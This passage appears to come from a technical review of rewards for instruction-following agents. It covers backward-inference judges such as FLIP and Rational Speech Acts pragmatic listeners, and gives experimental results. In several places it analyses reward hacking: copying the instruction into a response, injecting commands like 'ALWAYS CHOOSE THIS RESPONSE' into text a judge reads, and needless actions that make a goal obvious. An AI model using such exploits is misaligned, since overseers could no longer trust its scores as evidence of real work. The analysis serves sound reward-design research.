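Woodrow and Piech's case study gave a very different result. An expert teacher read four consecutive versions of a program by each of 100 students and summarised what the student understood. Woodrow and Piech compared each summary with a generic one that could describe any student. A good score should favour the expert's summary, whether the test uses programs from the period the teacher had seen or later ones. The table shows how often each method favoured the expert's summary. Chance would give 50%.

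| Method | Programs from the same period | Later programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptNCE | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| InfoNCE | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM | 27.3% | 18.4% |

GEM usually scored the generic summary above the expert's. Better priors could not have fixed this, because each comparison used one program and two summaries. The program's prior therefore cancels, and the result depends only on which summary makes the program more probable. A reward for a single instruction has the same structure, with the instruction in place of the program and two trajectories in place of the summaries. A score can therefore still favour generic text even if its formula estimates mutual information.

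It is less clear how much of the failure comes from GEM's formula, because GEM used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters while the other methods used a much stronger model. On the sentence pairs, GEM's correlation with the human probabilities was 0.15 with that model and 0.55 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But a weak model that guessed would have chosen the expert's summary about half the time, so GEM's results suggest a systematic bias towards the generic summary. A generic summary may make ordinary code slightly more probable, whoever wrote the code. If so, it would have no advantage in a multiple-choice test, because it would raise the probability of every student's program alike.

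Woodrow and Piech describe the case study as a proof of concept. They used the scores to evaluate finished texts, not to train a model, and none of their data came from an agent's trajectories. Neither the teacher's summaries nor the generic ones were written to get a high score, so the 88% figure is little evidence of how well PromptNCE would work against an agent that was trying to get one.

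## Having the judge write the instruction and comparing it with the original

A designer can avoid choosing distractors by giving the judge no list at all. The judge sees only the trajectory and writes the instruction, i′, that it thinks produced it. The reward is the similarity between this guess and the true instruction:

reward = s(i, i′), where the judge draws i′ from p(i′|τ)

Every instruction the judge could have written acts as an alternative, because the probabilities of all possible guesses sum to one. If the similarity s is 1 when the guess is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, the average reward over many guesses is p(i|τ), the raw instruction likelihood. Any advantage over that likelihood must come from the similarity function, which can give credit for a different wording of the same instruction and partial credit for a guess that is close but wrong.

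Generic behaviour usually scores badly because it gives the judge little information about the instruction. If an agent told to put the red mug in the sink (B) stands at the counter, the judge's best guess is "go to the counter" (A), which doesn't match B. A chatbot's "I don't know" also gets a low score. But generic behaviour can score well if the instruction is the one the judge would guess anyway. This method doesn't divide by the instruction's prior probability, so a judge shown a black screen would guess A, and an agent that received A would get the full reward.

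### FLIP and word overlap

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward for text that language models write. Its method, FLIP, shows the judge a response and asks it to infer the single instruction that most plausibly produced it. The prompt tells the judge to include any required format or constraints, be concise, and add nothing the response doesn't support.

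FLIP measures similarity by counting shared words, after removing capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Precision is the share of the guess's words that appear in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the guess. The reward is the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the guess + words in the original)

The table applies this to instruction B, "put the red mug in the sink", which has five words after the articles are gone.

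| The judge's guess | Shared words | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| put the red mug in the sink | 5 | 1.00 |
| put the blue mug in the sink | 4 | 0.80 |
| put both mugs in the sink | 3 | 0.60 |
| place the red cup in the basin | 2 | 0.40 |
| go to the counter | 0 | 0 |

A correct guess worded differently from the original gets half the score of a guess that names the wrong mug. If the agent holds the red mug up to the camera and never lets go (X), the score depends on whether the judge describes the behaviour or infers the instruction. A description might be "hold the red mug up to the camera", which scores 0.36, while the inferred instruction would be B, which gets the full score.

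Researchers who infer what users want have mostly avoided word overlap for this reason. *Forecasting Live Chat Intent from Browsing History* (2024) points out that a customer asking for an installation manual wants something different from one asking for installation services. It used GPT-4 to decide whether two intents matched. On 200 pairs, people agreed with about 92% of GPT-4's matches, and GPT-4 found about 83% of the matches people found. *VAGUE* (2024), a test of whether models can use a picture to work out what an ambiguous remark means, switched to multiple choice.

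Yet word overlap, measured by F1, worked best in FLIP's own tests. With four judges from the Qwen3 family, F1 picked the best of four responses 37.4% of the time. BERTScore, which compares numerical summaries of the words in context, scored 36.1%. Asking a 32-billion-parameter model to rate the similarity gave 31.8%, and asking the judge itself gave 21.0%. Wang, Brahman and colleagues suggest this is because instructions often depend on exact names. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar numerical summaries but share no words. This argument is weaker for a household robot whose instructions nearly all use the same few words.

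### Where FLIP's advantage comes from

The main test was RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses and the method has to score the best one highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. FLIP was right 34.5% of the time on 1,313 prompts, averaged over 13 small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The same models were right 21.0% of the time when asked to pick the best of the four directly, 19.7% when comparing them in pairs, and 17.3% when rating each from 1 to 10.

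The direct methods did worse than chance partly because ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors. Counting only valid verdicts raises FLIP to 40.2% and the best direct method to 34.3%. The next table breaks this down by type of prompt, using whichever direct method did best in each case.

| What separates good responses from bad | FLIP, all | Best direct method, all | FLIP, valid only | Best direct method, valid only |
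| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% | 61.3% | 40.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9% | 20.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Following precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Correct mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Among valid verdicts, FLIP has a large advantage only at spotting off-topic responses. The comparison is imperfect because each method failed on different prompts, and the ranking methods could see several responses at once. But the pattern makes sense, because an off-topic response answers some other instruction and the judge reconstructs that one. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually reveals the problem as clearly as a right one does.

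Some errors do change the guess, as when a response names pandas as the animal that symbolises the United States. Wang, Brahman and colleagues say this may lead the judge to guess that the question was about China. Such cases seem too rare to make FLIP a good test of accuracy. With judges of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP was better at judging whether responses stayed on topic (70.3% against 47.3%), but comparing responses in pairs was better for mathematics (36.1% against 26.3%) and facts (32.9% against 27.9%).

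Where they are available, reward models trained on human preferences do much better than FLIP. One with 0.6 billion parameters, from a series trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 71.6% on mathematics, while FLIP scored 26.3% with a model of the same size. The scoring rules differed slightly, but that could not explain the gap. FLIP's advantage is that it needs no preference data.

A simpler reward would skip the judge and count the words that the instruction and the response share. The researchers compared this with FLIP by generating 16 responses to each prompt and keeping the one that each reward scored highest. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, FLIP raised the success rate from 54.0% for a single response to 62.5%. Direct word overlap lowered it to 52.3%, so the judge's inference contributes something.

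They also used FLIP as a training reward. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it with GRPO on 12,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with eight responses per prompt. The table gives the average score on five tests of reasoning, science, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Training reward | 1.7-billion-parameter judge | 4-billion-parameter judge |
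| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Direct rating | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| FLIP | 64.6 | 64.9 |

These tests have checkable answers, so they measure the gains independently of the reward. The gains are small, and much of FLIP's lead with the smaller judge comes from IFEval, where it scored 81.3 against 78.0. The tests are also very different from completing tasks in an environment. The starting model could already answer most of the questions, and off-topic answers were one of the main things the reward could discourage.

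### Copying the instruction

The obvious exploit is to put the instruction in the response. If an answer begins "You asked for three causes of the French Revolution", the judge hardly needs to read the rest to infer the instruction. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested this by inserting GPT-5 mini's paraphrase of the instruction into a randomly chosen bad response. To attack the direct methods, they inserted commands such as "ALWAYS CHOOSE THIS RESPONSE". FLIP remained the most accurate method across all model sizes.

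That result is only partly reassuring, because FLIP started with a large lead and could lose a good deal of accuracy and still come first. The researchers also wrote the attacks in advance, while a model in training can try many variations and keep whatever gets the highest reward. The researchers acknowledge that defences against attacks designed for FLIP still need to be developed.

They give three reasons for thinking that copying is a limited problem. Responses that repeat the instruction are fairly rare, and a simple program can catch exact copies. Such responses are often good anyway. The judge's guess also still depends on the rest of the response, even when part of the instruction appears in it.

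The paper's best evidence on whether training with FLIP teaches a model to repeat the prompt is a comparison of the model's responses before and after training, measured on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions. Complete copies fell from 5.3% to 2.3% of responses and partial copies from 29.3% to 20.3%, while paraphrases barely changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%. The evidence is stronger because the model already paraphrased the prompt in about a third of its responses, so it had plenty of examples of the exploit to learn from and still did not use it more. But this is one model and one training run, and longer training or a weaker judge might give a different result.

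An agent that operates software can copy its instruction too, for instance by typing it into a search box. A designer can remove the agent's messages from the record before the judge sees it, but some tasks require the agent to type much of the instruction.

### Scoring the question without writing it

Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, had already used the same backward direction to choose among answers. Their Time-Reversed Language Models calculate the probability of the question given the answer, which is the raw instruction likelihood, so they need no similarity function. One version is an ordinary model prompted to produce the question. Another was trained on text in reverse order, as LEDOM later was.

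The researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 16 answers to each of 805 questions in AlpacaEval, and kept the highest-scoring answer to each. GPT-4 then compared that answer with its own. The win rates below are corrected for length.

| How the answer was chosen | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One answer, no choice | 24.4% |
| Probability of the answer given the question, ordinary model | 24.3% |
| Probability of the answer given the question, Gemini itself | 27.1% |
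| Probability of the question given the answer, ordinary model | 29.2% |
| Probability of the question given the answer, reversed model | 32.4% |

The two ordinary models came from the same family and were trained on the same text, so the difference between 24.3% and 29.2% is good evidence that the direction matters. Training on reversed text added about three more percentage points.

Yerram and colleagues also worked out what each score would do as a training reward, if a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Write q for the question, a for the answer, and α for a positive number that grows as the penalty weakens. Rewarding log p(a|q) gives a new model proportional to p(a|q)^(1+α), which simply makes the most probable answers more so. Rewarding log p(q|a) gives p(a|q) × p(q|a)^α. By Bayes' rule, if the two directions are consistent, this is proportional for any one question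 to

p(a|q)^(1+α) / p(a)^α

The backward score discourages generic replies because the denominator penalises answers that are common whatever the question. The researchers left training with this reward to future work.

Backward inference fails as an ordinary reward on harmful requests. If someone asks how to make a weapon, the right response is a refusal, but the response that best reveals the request is one that complies. Wang, Brahman and colleagues therefore left such prompts out of their tests, and suggest reversing the reward for them. They also left out questions with one-word answers, since "yes" or "Paris" could answer many questions.

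Yerram and colleagues generated several possible questions from each response and passed them to a safety filter. They blocked the response if the filter rejected enough of the questions. With one version of the method and one threshold, this caught 8 of 11 harmful questions that the filter had missed, and about 35% of a set of disguised ones. It blocked 2% of easy harmless questions and none of the harder ones. Low similarity to a harmful request would not show that a response was a good refusal, because nonsense would score just as low.

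### Guessing what someone was doing on a screen

Wang, Brahman and colleagues found no case in their data where different instructions could have led to the same response. Long written answers contain a lot of detail, but behaviour in an app often fits several goals. In Berkovitch's example, someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that particular restaurant, any sushi, or any restaurant nearby.

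To see how well people can infer such goals, two people who didn't know the data each wrote down the goal behind each of 50 recordings from websites and 50 from Android phones. A written goal counted as a match if any reasonable way of achieving it would also achieve the true goal, and vice versa. The people matched the true goal 80% of the time on websites and 76% on Android, compared with 44% and 59% for GPT-4 and 58% and 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

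On Android, the two people agreed with each other 94% of the time, far more often than they matched the actual goal. Many of their mistakes therefore came from information missing from the recordings. In one case the goal was "Turn WiFi on", but the WiFi was already on, so they guessed that the user wanted to see the WiFi settings. An agent that correctly left the WiFi alone would get a low reward for this task. It could get a higher reward by needlessly switching the WiFi off and on again, because that would make the goal obvious.

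Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, found the same problem in another collection of Android recordings. For example, if the task is to delete all emails from a certain sender and there are none, nothing in the recording shows that the user wanted to delete anything. For 100 recordings, the researchers asked experts to write the goal from the behaviour alone. Their small model scored 0.701 against these goals and 0.596 against the original goals.

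These scores count shared facts instead of shared words. A language model splits each description into separate facts, such as booking a flight, flying to Los Angeles and flying on Friday, and the program calculates F1 from them. This should give credit to "place the red cup in the basin", but each reward needs another call to a model.

Cohen and colleagues also improved the guesses by having a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, summarise each step separately before a trained version of the same model combined the summaries into a goal. On websites this scored 0.752, compared with 0.659 when the small model handled the whole recording at once and 0.730 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lead over the larger model is slight, since scores varied by about 0.016 when the researchers repeated the scoring. Their first attempts at training taught the model to invent details, and a judge that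 invents plausible details could reward an agent for things it never did. The model did this because the true goals contained facts that were missing from the summaries, and removing those facts from the training examples reduced the inventions.

All of these models are old, and newer ones should guess better, but even they can't recover a goal that left no trace. Berkovitch assumed that every recording achieved its goal, and *FC-MIR* (2025), which infers intent on mobile phones, notes that earlier recordings mostly show a single completed task. Accuracy on such recordings is weak evidence of what a judge will write when an agent fails halfway.

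### From text to agents

Researchers have tested parts of this idea on agents, but they have tested FLIP itself only on text. Wang, Brahman and colleagues list video and robotics as future work. The closest work on agents is the search agent by An and colleagues, whose reward compares a reconstructed question with the original, but a search record is mostly text. *Iron* makes a similar comparison for agents that operate software.

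In the older navigation work by Wang and colleagues, the agent moved through simulated buildings, and the judge scored the true directions instead of writing its own. Adding this score to the ordinary reward raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 40.6% to 42.5% and made almost no difference in familiar ones. In one example, an agent followed most of its directions but failed to recognise the laundry room and stopped 5.5 metres from the target. The judge gave its route 0.54, about the same as the 0.53 it gave an agent with different directions that reached its target exactly. Credit for partial progress is useful for learning, but this score does not separate success from failure.

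In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model what instruction an agent was following in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. They used the answers as new instructions for the recordings, much as *AgentBrew* does, and did not compare them with the original instructions. They calculated the reward from the similarity between a numerical summary of each step and one of the instruction. They also added instructions from fixed rules, because the model sometimes described things the agent had not done.

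For agents that operate screens, there is often better evidence than an inferred instruction. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a program can often check a web address, a form or a database directly. Where it can't, the usual alternative is a judge that knows the task. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the judge the instruction, selected parts of the trajectory and a list of conditions for success. That judge can check, for example, whether the WiFi is on, even if the agent's actions give no sign that this was requested.

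## Pragmatic listeners and what the speaker could have said instead

A person who says "put the red mug in the sink" could have said "put both mugs in the sink". Since they didn't, they probably want the other mug left where it is. A literal listener ignores this evidence and accepts any behaviour that makes the sentence true, while a pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose that sentence over the alternatives.

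In *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) give the example of a bakery that sells a plain apple pie, an apple pie with a crumb topping and a Black Forest cake. A customer who orders "apple pie" will get the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. If the only apple pie that day has the topping, the same order refers to that one.

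The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in 1975 by assuming that speakers cooperate, for instance by telling the truth and giving enough information. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, note that theories of this kind were hard to formalise and could predict the direction of an effect but not its size. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model turns Grice's idea into a calculation. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced it with an experiment on how people pick out coloured shapes.

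### A listener who imagines a speaker

Here, o is an outcome the speaker might want, u is a sentence, and P(o) is the probability, before anyone has spoken, that the speaker wants o. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each line below gives a set of numbers that still have to be divided by their total.

The literal listener, L0, rules out every outcome that makes the sentence false:

L0(o|u) ∝ P(o) if u is true of o, and 0 otherwise

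The speaker, S1, prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to the right outcome without too much effort:

S1(u|o) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(o|u) − cost(u)])

The pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L1(o|u) ∝ S1(u|o) × P(o)

Here exp(x) means e to the power of x. The cost can stand for the sentence's length or the difficulty of finding the words. The number α (alpha) controls how consistently the speaker picks the best sentence. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, explains that the speaker chooses at random when α = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best sentence as α grows. When α = 1 and there are no costs, the speaker uses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would understand it correctly.

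The alternatives enter through the speaker's total. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), which studies a game of describing pictures, spells out the difference: the literal listener's probabilities sum to one over the pictures in view, but the speaker's sum to one over all possible messages. Written out without costs, the speaker's formula is

S1(u|o) = L0(o|u)^α / [the sum of L0(o|u′)^α over every sentence u′]

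If another sentence describes the outcome better, it increases the denominator and lowers the probability of u. The pragmatic listener then treats u as weaker evidence for that outcome.

### Red mug, blue mug, both mugs

Suppose the speaker has three sentences, "red mug", "blue mug" and "both mugs", each short for an instruction to put those mugs in the sink. Either only the red mug ends up in the sink, only the blue mug does, or both do. These three outcomes are equally likely before the speaker says anything, and no sentence takes any effort to say.

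"Red mug" is true whether only the red mug or both mugs are in the sink, so the literal listener gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.5. "Both mugs" is true only if both are in the sink, so that outcome gets a probability of 1.

At α = 1, a speaker who wants only the red mug moved has one true sentence and always uses it. A speaker who wants both moved can use any of the three sentences. The literal listener would infer "both" with probability 0.5 after "red mug", 0.5 after "blue mug" and 1 after "both mugs". Dividing these by their sum, 2, gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so this speaker says "red mug" a quarter of the time. After hearing "red mug", the pragmatic listener gives "red only" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

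At α = 4, the three numbers become 0.0625, 0.0625 and 1. The speaker who wants both moved says "red mug" only about 6% of the time, and the probability of "red only" rises to 0.95. The table also includes a listener who assumes a careless speaker, who picks at random among the true sentences.

| Listener, after hearing "red mug" | Red only | Both | Blue only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
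| Pragmatic, careless speaker | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pragmatic, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pragmatic, α = 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Most of the change comes from how many true sentences the speaker could choose from. Three sentences are true when both mugs are in the sink, but only one is true when the red mug is there alone. Even a speaker who gives little thought to the listener therefore says "red mug" more often in the second case, which is enough to support the inference.

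A strong prior can outweigh what the speaker's choice of words suggests. Suppose people in this kitchen want both mugs moved 80% of the time and each single mug 10% of the time, and choose their words as at α = 1 above. Hearing "red mug" then raises the probability of "red only" from 0.10 to 0.33, but "both" remains more likely. Degen gives a similar example with "Alex ate some of the cookies", which normally suggests that Alex didn't eat them all. If Alex is known for finishing the plate, the sentence makes it less likely that he ate them all, but this can still be the best guess.

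### When doing more than was asked costs reward

A designer can use this model as a reward by scoring the agent with L1(o|u), where u is the instruction and o is the outcome the agent produced. At α = 1, an agent told "red mug" gets 0.80 for moving only that mug and 0.20 for moving both, whereas a literal judge scores the two outcomes equally. Doing more than was asked therefore divides the agent's score by 4 at α = 1, and by 18 at α = 4.

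This is more flexible than a fixed penalty for extra actions, because it depends on what the person could easily have said. It also depends on what the person cares about, which linguists express as a question that the conversation is meant to answer. Degen shows how to add such a question to the model. The speaker then tries to convey only the answer, and the listener's uncertainty about everything else doesn't matter. If the only question is whether the red mug ends up in the sink, "red only" and "both" give the same answer. The pragmatic listener is back to 0.50 for each, and the agent is not penalised for moving the blue mug too. A designer who wants to penalise side effects therefore has to assume that people care about them.

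For a given instruction, L1 divides by the same total for every outcome, so outcomes rank by S1(u|o) × P(o). The scores in earlier sections don't include P(o), the probability that a person would want the outcome at all. P(o) is different from both the instruction prior p(i) and the overall probability p(τ) of the agent's behaviour. It lowers the score of bizarre outcomes that nobody would ask for.

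### The person's sentence and the agent's behaviour as signals

In the mug calculation, the signal is the sentence the person gives the agent, and the calculation depends on what a speaker who wanted this outcome would have said. When a judge guesses the instruction from a trajectory, the agent is the sender and the trajectory is the signal, so the calculation depends on what the agent does under each instruction. The review *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) lists several extensions of these models to nonlinguistic communication, in which actions can carry the message.

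The two are easy to confuse because their formulas can be identical. At α = 1, the speaker's probability is proportional to L0(o|u) × exp(−cost(u)). Replacing L0 with the agent's own probabilities, p(τ|i), and exp(−cost) with the instruction prior, p(i), gives Bayes' rule for p(i|τ), the raw instruction likelihood. Without costs, the result is the ideal answer to the multiple-choice test. An exact judge therefore already compares the instruction with its alternatives as an RSA speaker does.

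The observer's probabilities come from how the agent behaves, while the pragmatic listener's come from how a speaker chooses what to say. An observer who knows the kitchen agent's habits takes X (holding up the red mug and never letting go) as certain proof that the instruction was B, "put the red mug in the sink". But a speaker who wanted X would have said something like "hold the red mug up to the camera". X doesn't satisfy B, so a literal listener who hears B gives X zero probability, and so does the pragmatic listener.

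The zero comes from the requirement that the sentence be true, not from the alternatives. That requirement is in effect a check on completion, and a real judge can apply it only if it can see whether the mug reached the sink. The agent can't change what people mean by "in the sink", but without this check it can raise its score by changing its own habits, for example by moving in a way that makes its goal plain to a watcher, which roboticists call legible motion.

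Agents that work alongside a person also have to distinguish these roles. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and words. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, picks out the important actions, and uses a language model to calculate how likely the person's words are as a summary of some of them. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given its remaining uncertainty about the goal. If the person has put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant should bring three of each.

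Tan and colleagues warn that the assistant must not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it did, an assistant that had stood still might conclude that the person's goal required no help. An agent that had picked up the blue mug by mistake could likewise conclude that someone had wanted it. CLIPS avoids this by updating its beliefs only on the person's words and actions and the state of the world.

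Tan and colleagues found that CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, in both a puzzle game with keys and doors and a simulated household. It also beat a system that followed instructions literally and one that inferred goals from actions alone. The researchers used older language models without instruction training for the word probabilities, because these models spread probability more widely. A designer who uses a newer chat model as a speaker may get probabilities that are too extreme.

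An outside observer can use everyone's actions. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, modelled an observer who hears a person's request and watches the person and a robot work towards one of four coloured gems. The model's guesses correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the same 20 animations, and the request helped both the people and the model identify the right gem sooner. A judge that scores an agent is also outside the scene, so it can reasonably use the agent's movements as evidence of the agent's goal. In this game, that goal is also what the person wants, because the team shares one goal and plans well, but a half-trained agent may be pursuing something other than what the person wants.

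### Choosing a route by how well the instruction describes it

Two studies of robot-style navigation tested pragmatic listening with speaker models trained on human instructions. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained two neural networks, a base listener that turns instructions into actions and a base speaker that turns actions into instructions. The base listener proposes 40 sequences of actions, and the base speaker calculates how probable the instruction is given each sequence. The pragmatic listener chooses the sequence with the highest weighted combination of the two networks' scores.

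Their example shows how alternatives matter even when nobody has listed them. The instruction is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The base listener walks past two objects and continues to a sofa, which the instruction permits. But "go to the sofa" would have described that route more easily. The speaker's probabilities sum to one over all sentences, so when a route has a better description, the speaker gives the original instruction less probability. The pragmatic listener therefore stops earlier.

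The table gives the percentage of instructions that led to the correct final state. SAIL is a set of virtual hallways. The other three tests involve instructions for mixing liquids in beakers (Alchemy), moving figures around (Scene) or rearranging shapes (Tangrams). The two SAIL rows use the version that sets any unknown starting direction relative to the route.

| Test | Base listener | Pragmatic listener |
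| --- | --- | --- |
| SAIL, one sentence | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| SAIL, several sentences | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| Alchemy | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Scene | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Tangrams | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The largest gain came on instructions with several sentences, where an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. In the other version of that test, which fixes the unknown starting direction, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 24.5%. Each listener and speaker was a group of ten networks, so part of the gains could come from combining more networks. The researchers therefore compared the pragmatic system with a group of 20 base listeners. The pragmatic system still did better, scoring 71.6% against 68.5% on single-sentence SAIL and leading by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on the other three tests.

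The same idea worked much better for writing instructions than for following them. When the system wrote candidate instructions and chose the one its own listener model would follow most reliably, people reached the right result in Alchemy 75.3% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the base speaker's instructions. In Tangrams, people did better with the system's instructions (88.0%) than with human-written ones (66.0%). People evidently don't always choose the clearest sentence, which is a problem for a listener model based on the assumption that they do.

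*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to photographs of real buildings. The instructions averaged 29 words, and an attempt counted as a success if it ended within three metres of the target. A follower network proposed up to 40 routes, each ending in a different place or facing a different way, and the speaker network rescored them. The researchers gave the speaker's score almost all the weight. The table shows success rates for three ways of choosing a route with the same follower.

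| How the agent chose its route | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower's best action at each step, no search | 66.4% | 35.5% |
| Search, follower's score | 68.4% | 43.7% |
| Search, mostly speaker's score | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The search accounts for 8.2 percentage points of the improvement in unfamiliar buildings, and the speaker's score for another 10.9. In familiar buildings, where the follower was already more reliable, the speaker's score added only 1.7 points. On a separate test set of new buildings, the whole procedure raised success from 35.1% to 53.5%. But when the rules of a competition required the agent to walk every route it considered, it walked an average of 1,257 metres per instruction to choose a route that averaged less than 12 metres.

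The speaker's score in these experiments is a raw instruction likelihood, with no correction for the instruction prior and no list of distractors. It worked well mainly because the speaker scored only a restricted set of routes. The follower had already selected them as reasonable attempts at the instruction, and the search excluded routes that passed through the same place twice facing the same way. A route that merely lingered in front of every object mentioned in the instruction would therefore have had little chance of reaching the speaker.

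The two networks also made different mistakes. The follower had to commit to a route one step at a time, while the speaker could evaluate the complete route. In one example, the instruction was to walk into a bedroom and turn at a table clock. There were two bedrooms, and the follower chose the one without a clock. The speaker could detect that the instruction described that route poorly.

Increasing the number of candidate routes from 5 to 40 raised the success rate from 50.3% to 54.6%, so the speaker could still help choose among somewhat more routes. But Fried, Hu and colleagues warn that searching all possible routes for the one with the highest speaker score might not be desirable, even if it were possible. The speaker had learned only from sensible routes, and its probabilities may be wrong for strange ones. Reinforcement learning comes closer to searching all routes, because the agent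 can gradually make any behaviour more common if it scores well. Wang and colleagues used a similar score as part of a training reward, but the gain in unfamiliar buildings was much smaller than the gain from reranking. The two systems differ too much to compare directly, but the gain from reranking is only weak evidence for using the same score as a reward.

### Are people this rational?

Frank and Goodman tested RSA by showing people three objects that differed in features such as shape and colour. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group guessed which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which gave an estimate of the prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the second group's.

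Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, show that the second figure is less impressive than it looks. In about a third of the original items, the word fitted only one object, so a literal reading was enough. In about 40%, reasoning could not determine which object was meant. Only about 17% had an answer that required pragmatic reasoning. In the new data they collected, RSA fitted listeners' choices no better than a model of a literal listener who prefers eye-catching objects. People in the speaker's role chose informative words, but those in the listener's role rarely made use of this.

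Duff and colleagues distinguish simple cases, which a listener can solve by imagining a careless speaker, from complex ones, which require imagining a speaker who chooses words to help the listener. In an earlier experiment they describe, 51 people played many rounds and found the intended object 77% of the time in simple cases and 57% in complex ones. A statistical model of the results classed about 30% of people as literal listeners, 56% as able to solve only the simple cases, and 14% as able to solve both.

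The mug example is a simple case, as the 0.75 for a careless speaker shows. By these estimates, about 70% of people could draw that inference. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, found that people did better if they were good at logical reasoning or at understanding other people's mental states. But *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) points out that good scores in these games don't always show that someone reasoned in the way the model describes. Duff and colleagues argue that people start with simple strategies and switch to more demanding ones only if the task makes it worthwhile.

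For a reward, the weakness of human listeners matters less than it might seem, because the human is the speaker and the judge is a machine that can do the reasoning itself. The method depends on speakers choosing informative words, and there is better evidence that they do. However, the evidence about speakers comes from people choosing single words for shapes on a screen, and Goodman and Frank point to a large literature on speakers who are egocentric, make mistakes or have habits of their own. Speakers also often say more than they need to. If someone regularly says "only the red mug" when they mean only that one, a plain "red mug" is weaker evidence that the blue one should stay.

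A speaker who lacks information is a bigger problem than a careless one. Suppose that half of the people who want every mug in the sink haven't noticed the blue mug, and so always say "red mug". The other half choose their words as before, at α = 1. The group as a whole now says "red mug" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the probability of "red only" given that phrase falls from 0.80 to 0.62. An agent that hears "red mug" and leaves the blue mug alone will then be wrong about 38% of the time.

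The model can allow for this by having the listener also infer what kind of speaker is talking. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) cites versions in which the listener considers what the speaker knows and whether the speaker has aims other than giving information. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) compared children and adults as speakers and reports that people do something similar. But each addition gives the agent's designer another quantity to estimate, such as how often users overlook a mug, and the designer may have no good way to find it out.

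### Which sentences could the speaker have used?

The mug example gives the speaker three sentences to choose from, and the result depends on which three. Without "both mugs", a speaker who wants both moved has to say "red mug" or "blue mug", and the probability of "red only" drops from 0.80 to 0.67. Adding "only the red mug" to the original three lowers it to 0.57, because a speaker who wants only the red mug moved now has a clearer way to say so. With these four sentences and α = 4, the probability is 0.51, so the inference almost disappears.

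Degen writes that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives" and regards this as partly an advantage, since researchers can test which set of sentences best explains what people do. The cost term also helps, because "only the red mug" is longer than "red mug", and giving it a cost of 2 at α = 1 restores the probability of "red only" to 0.76. Choosing sentences and costs this way works for explaining existing data, but a reward designer has to set them in advance, and an agent will learn from whatever they imply, so the choice of alternative instructions needs its own justification.

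A learned speaker does not need a written list of alternatives, because a language model spreads its probability over every possible sentence. Different wordings of the same instruction therefore compete with each other again. The sentence is also no longer guaranteed to be true, because a neural network, unlike the formal speaker, may give a high probability to a false description.

Even when the alternative sentences are agreed on, the exact calculation is usually impossible. An RSA listener has to consider every sentence for every outcome, and Goodman and Frank note that the computation can become prohibitive as the number of outcomes or sentences grows. To keep the calculation manageable, the navigation systems considered at most 40 routes, and Tan and colleagues used problems with few enough goals to list them all.

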